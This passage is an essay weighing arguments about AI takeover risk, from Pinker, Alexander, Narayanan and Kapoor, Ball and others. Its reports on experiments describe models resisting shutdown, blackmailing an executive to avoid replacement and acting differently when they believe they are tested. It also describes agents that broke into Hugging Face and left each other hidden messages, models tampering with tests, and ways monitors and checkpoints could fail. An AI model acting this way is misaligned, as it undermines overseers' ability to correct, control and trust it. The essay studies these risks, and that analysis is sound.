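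Alexander made a similar point in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), against critics who thought that technologists had imagined a ruthless machine in their own image. He parodied them by arguing that Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. The resemblance is as close as any the critics had found, yet black holes exist. People who look for such resemblances will find them whether or not what they are looking at is real.

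The long run of false alarms is harder to dismiss. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming among the ways people have expected industrial technology to end civilisation, and none has done so. It also finds hardly any popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution, or even in the 1860s, when trains and mass production were changing ordinary life. The habit of predicting catastrophe therefore seems to be modern and cultural, and we should somewhat discount a prediction supported mainly by its popularity.

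Yet Palladium also says we should evaluate each prediction on its own reasoning. The record of past predictions is less reassuring than it looks, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it. Some of the earlier fears also had a basis. Kaplan himself counts biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, among the real existential risks.

The objection is still right on one point, that vivid stories distort people's judgement of probability. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely a deadly flood was anywhere in North America, from any cause, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a deadly flood. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, since a flood in California is also a flood in North America. The earthquake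 made the flood easier to picture, and people mistook this for evidence that it was more likely.

Pinker opens his November essay with a story that invites the same mistake, the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote in 2025. An AI called Consensus-1 waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in their bunkers. Each added detail makes the story more gripping but less probable. If ten independent details each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 11 per cent.

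The obvious reply is that the details are only an example. In a discussion that Hanania published on his blog, a reader lists other routes, such as taking control of nuclear weapons, breaking into critical infrastructure, or blackmailing powerful people, and observes that only one of them has to work. This is correct, so disproving one story does little damage to the general claim, but the general claim also gives critics much less to test. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* complains that the account of how AI would destroy the world is vague. It reports that Coxon, when pressed for specifics, offered a synthetic virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure, which it regards as crises that might cost lives but would not end civilisation. Warnings like Coxon's therefore sound like a film when they describe the catastrophe in detail and vague when they don't.

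Casey Mock, a writer on technology, finds a different fault with the stories. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes him comparing the forecasts to fan fiction, which "tends to leave out the messy parts". Mock thinks the forecasters assume that officials and executives respond sensibly to good arguments, and so leave out bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalry. His example is Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, who turned to OpenAI when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. This is a better criticism than the one about films because it identifies something the stories get wrong. But it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, since impulsive officials might ruin an AI's plan or might give it weapons.

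### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In his letter, Pinker argues that people who describe doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, then to clever people, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at solving some problems and bad at others. By Robbins's account, he says in the November essay that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir. If so, "smarter than humans" is incomplete unless we say what the machine is smarter at.

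The Persuasion article compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which people judge subjectively. It cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who in 1983 proposed several separate intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal ones. A program that passes the bar exam isn't necessarily fit to practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element the g factor. In an email discussion with Pinker, Hanania suggested that critics have attacked this concept with such bad arguments that its defenders may now be too ready to place every species, and machines too, on a single scale of intelligence.

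Alexander does believe in something like that line. His basic case is simple. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human beings. He then offers evidence that mental abilities tend to rise together:

- In animals, researchers have found a general factor like g among rats and among primates, and something similar in birds. Alexander suggests that it may depend on little more than the number of neurons.
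- In AI, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on any one test.
- The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of a model's capabilities, which Alexander likens to an IQ score and finds close to most people's impression of how good each model is.

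Alexander also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues wrote as a joke in 2017. They argued that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions. A snake is long but not tall, and a tall, thin person is neither bigger nor smaller than a short, fat one. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. He concludes that words such as "big" and "smart" are ambiguous in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

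This is a good answer to Persuasion but only a partial answer to Pinker. It shows that we can compare minds overall, but not that the abilities people have tested include the ones a takeover would need, such as carrying out a secret plan for months against opposition. Alexander himself sees current AI's abilities as quite uneven. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he wrote that AI is in one sense already "smart" enough for most office work, since it can answer questions about quantum physics, but that it is confused, hallucinates, lacks awareness of its situation, and is poor at acting on its own initiative. He expects these weaknesses to shrink because they have been shrinking. If progress continues, he argues, a system that is better than us at many things will eventually be better than us even at its worst subjects.

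Past forecasts favour Alexander here. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, recalls that in 2022 Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, while he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities. In one blunder, GPT-3 failed to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time of his open letter, Alexander could point to an unreleased OpenAI model that, according to the company, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics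 of fluid flow.

Pinker has conceded part of this. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. Still, Alexander slightly overstates the failure when he treats a doubt about exponential improvement as a prediction that improvement will stop. Pinker's mistake about how far the method would go also doesn't show that he is wrong about what intelligence is.

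Both men also accept that progress must level off somewhere. Persuasion relies heavily on this point in its case against recursive self-improvement, arguing that nearly all real processes settle into a steady state in which no further improvement is possible. Besides, programs have been writing programs for decades. Software translated the first programming languages that resembled ordinary notation into machine instructions, and a chatbot that turns an English request into code is the latest stage of the same development.

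The comparison with translation fits when someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet. It fits less well when an AI agent chooses which experiment to run on the next model, because the machine then contributes some of the ideas. A steady state could also lie well above human ability, and Alexander says no one has given a reason for progress to stop just before that level. But he can't say where it will stop either. In June he called self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his view of the future, and said it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". The takeover scenario depends on progress continuing well past human level, and so far neither side has a theory that predicts whether it will.

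### Whether intelligence brings a desire to dominate

In an earlier statement carried by ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker makes his best-known objection, that takeover stories confuse intelligence with a will to power. He argues that the two go together in humans because we are products of natural selection, which is a competition, but that solving problems does not require a wish to rule. IT之家 reports that he makes the same objection to the paperclip machine in his letter.

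Most people who fear a takeover accept Pinker's premise that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers that a very capable machine need not be dangerous, while they infer that high intelligence wouldn't make a machine kind, and then appeal to instrumental convergence. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* points out that people could be a resource for a superintelligence as well as an obstacle to it. Such a machine would no more want to dominate us than a builder wants to dominate the ants under a new house.

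The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained instrumental convergence in a podcast debate with Pinker some years ago. A commenter under *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* on the Alignment Forum mainly remembers Pinker thinking that people worried about AI were projecting a will to power onto software. That objection doesn't answer Russell's argument. A chess program doesn't desire pieces, but it protects its queen because losing the queen usually means losing the game.

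Pinker's objection has force against a simple version of the thesis. The chess program protects its queen but doesn't try to stop anyone from switching off the computer, because its calculations cover only the board. Whether a language model working as an agent would take its own shutdown into account depends on how its developers trained it, and we can't deduce this from the word "goal". Robert Wright, who wrote *The God Test*, argues in Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. If so, training might produce drives that nobody put there, as evolution did. But developers select behaviour that earns high ratings, whereas evolution selected whatever left the most descendants.

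Kaplan objects to nearly all the vocabulary of this debate. He warned Mounk that he would interrupt whenever Mounk used human terms for software or credited it with intentions. If a manufacturer discovers that children can choke on its toy, we call that an unexpected hazard, not the toy's plan. He thinks an AI agent that does damage is likewise a product with an unexpected hazard, and that the people who built and tested it are to blame.

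This is sensible advice about blame, but it doesn't help much with prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and reply that it depends on how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that they need the answer, because a thing that really wants something will behave differently from a thing that doesn't. The objection is fair about wanting, though consciousness may have little to do with it. Safety depends on whether a system that finds its usual route blocked will search for another, including routes its developers never considered. Researchers can test this without settling whether the system has a mind.

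### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research ran one such test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned the model that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could ask for it and allow the shutdown, leaving the task unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown.

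In an early version of the test, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. In later tests with more models and other wordings, some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models. They also depended on how strongly the instructions stressed that the model must allow the shutdown, and on whether the wording suggested that the model's own survival was at stake.

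Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the early version and found that the models had received conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. They attributed the original result to confusion about which instruction mattered more and saw no need to assume a survival drive. Palisade's later results weaken this explanation for some models, which kept interfering under fairly clear instructions. But those results don't establish a survival drive either, because a model rewarded heavily in training for finishing tasks may treat the shutdown as another obstacle.

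In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and let each one read and send emails. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. An explicit instruction not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

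Critics replied that the researchers had contrived the situation, and the researchers largely agreed. They had deliberately closed off milder options, placed the compromising information where the model would find it, and seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test. This difference makes the headline rates very hard to interpret. The scenario, with its affair, deadline and computer facing shutdown, resembles the plot of a thriller, and the model may merely be continuing the story as the thousands of thrillers it learned from would.

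Mounk mentions the suggestion that models learned how an AI is supposed to behave from the science fiction in their training text. If that happened in Anthropic's experiment, the blackmail came from imitation and not from any calculation about survival. This doesn't help people who dismiss the danger, because an agent imitating a villain would still send real threats if it had access to real email. Developers could perhaps remove this cause by changing the training text, but the behaviour would be much harder to remove if it came from the pursuit of goals as such.

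The two experiments therefore refute a strong form of Pinker's objection, that software will not resist people unless somebody builds in a will to power. Nobody built one into these models, yet some resisted. The experiments don't show that resistance follows from almost any goal, as instrumental convergence requires, since several models complied and a change of wording could alter the result completely. The rates come from 2025 models that their developers have since replaced, so they are not reliable estimates for the systems of late 2026.

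A real incident in July 2026 suggests that finishing a task can matter more to an AI agent than survival. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they left each other messages in file names. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* cites a message, reported by the auditing group METR, in which one agent told another to go ahead if it would "accept_permadeath". Singal reads this as evidence of self-sacrifice within the group. A single file name proves little, but this one is hard to reconcile with an inborn fear of death. It is consistent with instrumental convergence, which holds that a system has reason to preserve itself only while doing so helps with its task.

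### Whether a clever machine would pursue one goal to absurdity

Pinker also thinks the paperclip scenario is self-contradictory. The machine is supposed to be clever enough to outwit the human race, yet too dim to realise that people who order paperclips don't want to be turned into them. In the passage that ArtsJournal reprints, he calls a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others "artificially stupid". He adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge.

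The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from acting on it. A tax adviser may understand what legislators intended and still look for the loophole, because clients pay for lower taxes. A machine could likewise know what its makers meant but pursue something slightly different because its training rewarded that. The result could then be "stupid" from our point of view even if the machine is good at choosing means to its end.

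Language models have nevertheless made the original paperclip example look dated. Bostrom and others developed it when they expected programmers to write a goal into the machine, much as King Midas stated his wish. Today's models learn from human writing and pick up much of what people take for granted. A chatbot asked for more paperclips will probably suggest a supplier. In this respect Pinker was right about where the technology was heading, though he underestimated its power.

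The version that Alexander defends is less exotic. As Robbins summarises it, a machine can have goals beyond those that its builders intended. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a test. They hope that it will learn to write good code, but it may learn to tamper with the test, which earns the same reward for less work. No single absurd goal is necessary. The model only has to learn something close to what its developers wanted, and then apply it where the difference matters. Singal sees a small instance in the July break-in, whose agents pursued their assigned task so single-mindedly that breaking federal law did not stop them. (Kaplan puts the same episode down to an incompetent test.)

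Pinker's remark about a sophisticated society is also weaker now for another reason. IT之家 reports that in his letter he admits he did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly, and finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race come from the group that warned about it. His earlier reassurance depended on the good sense of the people who build and deploy the machines. If they are more reckless than he supposed, they may also put a badly trained system in charge of something important. The admission doesn't commit him to expecting a takeover, but he now names uncontrolled AI agents, along with cyberattacks and bioterrorism, among the dangers he takes seriously. He wants careful engineering under independent oversight, with people accountable for the results and in control of the machines. This moves him away from dismissing doom scenarios and somewhat closer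 to the concern about complexity and unregulated deployment.

### Whether thinking can replace experiment and physical means

Another objection in Pinker's letter, perhaps his best, is that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. However well it reasons, it can't deduce from a textbook how a new virus will spread or whether an untried alloy will crack. Experiments also take time, so an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for bacteria to grow.

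One of Hanania's readers found it "pretty easy to imagine" that an advanced AI would quickly make discoveries that let it overpower humanity by brute force. But how easily we can imagine something is poor evidence that it will happen, for the reason Tversky and Kahneman found. Alexander's Navier–Stokes example doesn't help much either, because mathematics is the one field in which thinking alone can solve a problem. The drug-discovery system that generated thousands of possible chemical weapons is a better guide to the physical sciences. It produced its list on a computer, and someone would still have had to make and test each substance.

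The objection therefore rules out a takeover in an afternoon by pure thought, but not a slower one. An AI agent could direct experiments in automated laboratories or persuade people to carry them out. It could also look for overlooked connections in published results. Many ways of killing large numbers of people need no new science, since nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses already exist. In worrying about bioterrorism, Pinker himself assumes that AI could help people overcome some of the practical difficulties.

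The Persuasion article suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in any doom scenario and seeing how much more plausible it becomes. An AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one. This is a good reason not to give up the technology lightly. But a company would have to test the vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and get them to people, while a virus copies itself and spreads unaided. If thinking is no substitute for physical work, this will often limit defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more of that work to do.

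AI systems run on chips that people make and electricity that people generate. Robbins reports that Pinker, in the November essay, counts this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, since a system that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. Alexander replies, also according to Robbins, that people will hand over the power themselves.

*AI 2027* is consistent with that answer. Its AI, Consensus-1, spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before killing the people in its way. A system that depended on people for its power supply would have good reason to behave well until it could do without them. That dependence protects us only while people control the chips, power stations and factories, and refuse to give a machine the means to replace them. The scenario can survive Pinker's objection only if a great many people cooperate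 with the machine for months or years without recognising what it is doing.

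## Whether people would notice and stop a dangerous AI in time

A takeover that needs many people's unwitting help for months or years gives them many chances to notice it. Critics who rely on this argument claim that people decide what an AI system may do, hand over control slowly, and would take it back if something went wrong. These critics can accept that AI is improving quickly and that an AI might pursue goals that conflict with ours.

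### From invention to everyday use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages:

1. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models.
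2. *Innovation* turns those methods into products that people can use.
3. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
4. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of the technology, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

Invention can be fast, but the later stages depend on things a better model cannot supply. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better driving allowed more realistic trials, and the trials produced data for better driving. That took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand the trials until the previous round had gone well.

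New technologies take time to adopt and spread because people have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Adoption is slow partly because complex models are harder to test for every situation that may arise, and partly because regulators already supervise products such as medical devices.

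*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so there are many points at which to step in. The paper argues that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since the obstacles lie outside the system. But a footnote adds that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is a large concession if Amodei is right that the process has begun.

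The argument also leaves out some of the most worrying cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI. They also note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face came out of a test, which did not depend on businesses adopting a product. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in the job market, but it offers little protection against a criminal with a capable model.

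### What adoption figures measure

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most claims of rapid adoption confuse access with use. They give several examples of how an impressive figure shrinks on closer inspection:

| Headline figure | Closer look |
|---|---|
| 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024 | It accounted for 0.5–3.5% of working hours |
| A majority of doctors used AI, according to the American Medical Association | About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, against 11% in 2023 |
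| ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months | A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million |
| OpenAI offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering | Almost a year later, under 1% of users used one on a given day |

These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and the last one changed quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a switch that automatically chose a model for each question, and Narayanan and Kapoor report in their guide that use of thinking models rose dramatically. Few of those users had decided to adopt these models. Once people rely on a service, its supplier can give all of them a new capability in one update, without the slow stage in which each user weighs the change.

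Economic conditions in 2026 are still consistent with AI spreading slowly. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them about jobs, because growth was average, US unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But he disagrees with them about safety, because AI develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee.

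Surveys of firms measure how far ordinary businesses have adopted AI, while figures from AI laboratories measure how much AI helps to build the next AI. Most causes of delay are weak in laboratories because the developer is also the user, the work is already on computers, and a failed experiment rarely hurts a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that AI development already relies heavily on AI. Low adoption by firms therefore can't refute the fear that AI will improve itself, and heavy use in laboratories can't show that hospitals have handed over their decisions to AI.

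For the laboratories, the most relevant test is whether AI can do research on its own. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 concluding that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor call this early evidence from two case studies. Even if the finding holds more widely, agents could still greatly speed up research by doing the parts people assign to them.

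Average adoption rates can also hide the most important dependence. If only 1 per cent of organisations relied on AI, but those organisations ran the payment networks, adoption would look negligible until the AI failed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the claims that AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. It also denies that people can make AI safe by controlling it from outside without aligning it.

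### Capability and power

This last disagreement depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A model that can fill in a bank transfer perfectly has no power over anyone's money until somebody connects it to an account. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think the way to prevent disaster is to keep capable systems from gaining power. People who fear superintelligence tend to think this can't be done, so they concentrate on alignment.

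Engineers can limit a system's power in many ways, such as giving it only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a set threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor.

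They also think that organisations promote machines much as they promote employees. Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a machine that takes orders so literally would never reach a position where it could do serious damage.

This is convincing for a machine that is dangerous because it is stupid, but less so for one that behaves well only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it. But in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved far less often when its output described the situation as a test. If later models have the same tendency, a model's good record in minor jobs will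 be weaker evidence than an employee's.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by tests in which a chatbot persuades people to give a small bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. The prediction about persuasion matters a great deal because an AI that could talk an administrator into giving it a password could use its capability to gain power that no one had decided to give it.

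### Checkpoints on the way to a takeover

Other critics put the same hope in a simpler form. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it as follows:

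1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it became a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

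*Conclusion:* people can prevent an existential threat from superintelligent AI by making the right decisions at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be important choices, as do many people who fear a takeover. They dispute which of the checkpoints in the second premise would work. They think the later checkpoints would be nearly useless once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems without being granted access, and copy itself to many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would disrupt society.

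This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A critic who doubts that superintelligence can exist will not accept that it could do all this. But the point about power grids and banks would also apply to an ordinary system that people had come to depend on.

Swoboda and colleagues think that deciding not to build a dangerous AI is more promising, but that people may not manage the two things it requires. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to build one, but new abilities sometimes appear without warning, and explanations of how a model works can be plausible but wrong. Competing companies and countries would then have to agree to stop. None of the leading laboratories joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. However, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, so the refusal may not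 be final.

The premises show only that people *could* prevent a catastrophe. Coxon and Hubinger presumably believe this too, or they would have little reason to warn anyone. To dismiss the danger, a critic has to show that people probably *would* prevent it.

### Human weakness as the real danger

A related argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, gullible or malicious, so we should work on those faults and not on imaginary superintelligences. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty:

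1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. We have good reason to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If the third and fourth statements are true, there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios.

*Conclusion:* there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios.

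They find the fourth statement plausible but doubt the others. Against the first, they imagine researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose results become dangerous in combination. A defender could call the failure to foresee this a human frailty, but then every accident with any technology comes from human frailty, and the premise doesn't help us decide what to do. They doubt the second because people may be unable to overcome their limits well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

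The fifth premise is probably the weakest. Nobody has shown that society lacks the resources to work on both problems. Studying a takeover scenario may also be the best way to find out which human faults matter, just as hospitals study how patients die from careless mistakes in order to prevent them.

The two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because the first depends on people acting wisely at the decisive moments, while in the second the main danger is that people will act unwisely. Someone who believes the second has good reason to be wary of the first, and is already close to sharing the concern about complexity.

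### Why Dean Ball does not expect doom

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House (not the science writer Philip Ball), expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. He still thinks it highly unlikely that one could wipe out or enslave humanity. In *2023 Or, Why I am Not a Doomer* (2026), he shares Pinker's view that reasoning can't replace observation and experiment. He argues that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would not have invented all of modern science.

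Dean Ball argues that some things are impossible to predict, no matter how intelligent the predictor is. If a dry planet were about to acquire an atmosphere and rain, even a superintelligence would have to wait to see exactly where its rivers and lakes would be in 50 years, because no calculation could reach the answer faster than nature does. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and Ball thinks that economies and living things often behave in the same way. Much knowledge is also hidden or scattered. No single employee of the chipmaker TSMC has all of the company's knowledge about making chips, and some of that knowledge can't be written down.

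A takeover would need money, secret knowledge and success in many unpredictable situations, and it would repeatedly face procedures that people oversee. Dean Ball doesn't think any one of these obstacles is decisive, but he thinks that together they would stop even a misaligned AI with no special safeguards around it. He also expects competition to help, because customers won't let an AI act for them unless they can trust its judgement.

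His critics answer that he has set the standard too high. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a forum post replying to him, argues that an AI need not be all-knowing to defeat us, only better than we are. A commenter under his own essay observes that the takeover in *AI 2027* uses ordinary politics, factories and biological weapons, which people can already manage. This is a fair reply to the example of the planet. A general doesn't need to predict every movement in a battle, because he can change his plan as he goes. But the obstacles themselves remain, and they have ruined plenty of human conspiracies.

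Dean Ball's own caveat may be more damaging. He imagines a future model, Claude 10, so deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and large organisations that people can hardly imagine life without it. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on text that records this dependence. He admits nobody knows how much harder this would make alignment. Many of the procedures meant to stop a takeover would by then run on the AI.

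### What it takes to intervene

All these arguments assume that when something goes wrong, people can act. For that, four things have to be true:

1. There is a visible warning.
2. Somebody understands what it means.
3. That person, or someone they can convince, has the authority to act.
4. People can switch the system off at a bearable cost.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI service from an outside company to detect sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), assign beds and order medicines, and an update makes it worse at detecting sepsis.

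Much simpler software has already failed in ways that were hard to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis tool from the company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. They cite it to explain why medicine adopts complex AI slowly, yet hospitals were using it. Doctors soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. When a patient dies after the tool misses the sepsis, the death looks much like any other sepsis death, so the harm appears as a slightly higher death rate, which is a far less clear warning than a plane crash.

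The Epic tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting that a doctor had made the diagnosis. An expert could find this mistake by checking the tool's inputs, but a language model has no comparable short list of inputs to check. Hospitals may also not know that the supplier has changed the model, and staff who have relied on it for years may have lost the skill to judge its answers.

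The people who notice a problem may lack the authority to stop the service. A doctor can overrule it for one patient but can't withdraw it from the other hospitals. A manager may be able to suspend it, but only the supplier can restore the earlier version, and a regulator may want proof of harm first. People also have an incentive to delay, because anyone who stops the service and turns out to be wrong will take the blame for the cancelled operations, whereas those who wait will share the blame with everyone else.

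*The difficulty of switching off.* In the first month, the hospitals can return to their old procedures, but after five years they may have no one left who knows how to assign beds by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, but some services have no safe state. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, financial markets added new circuit breakers, which pause trading. Investors can usually wait for trading to resume. But people can't buy food if a payment network stops, and hospitals have to keep treating patients.

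All of these failures could happen even if the AI had no goals of its own. An AI with its own goals would make them all more likely, since it would have reason to hide the warning, mislead the experts, and make itself hard to remove.

We can learn little from the number of checkpoints until we know whether they would fail together. As a hypothetical example, if each of the four requirements is met 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an intervention succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. Five independent checkpoints would then all fail in only about one in 200 cases. But if a shared cause, such as dependence on the same supplier, makes all five fail together, the chance of complete failure stays near 34 per cent.

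### Preparing to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to succeed without preparation. They want governments to make *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, their main approach to catastrophic risk. The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They object that nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if a single barrier fails.

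Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would support the four requirements. Early-warning systems and mandatory accident reporting would make problems visible. More technical expertise in government would help officials understand them, and whistleblower protection would help people who see a problem reach someone who can act. Backup systems would make switching off an AI less disruptive. Most of these measures would be useful whoever is right about superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour wide access to AI, including downloadable models, and they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

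Their reassurance therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not done. Kapoor and Narayanan warn in a 2026 essay that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks, and that downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. They blame decades of accumulating procedure and vetoes for the US government's weakness at this kind of work. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, where both sides of the debate largely agree. Some members of Congress had urged better coordination on cyber risks, but as of May 2026 their effort had not gone beyond a letter.

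## How people could stop understanding the systems they depend on

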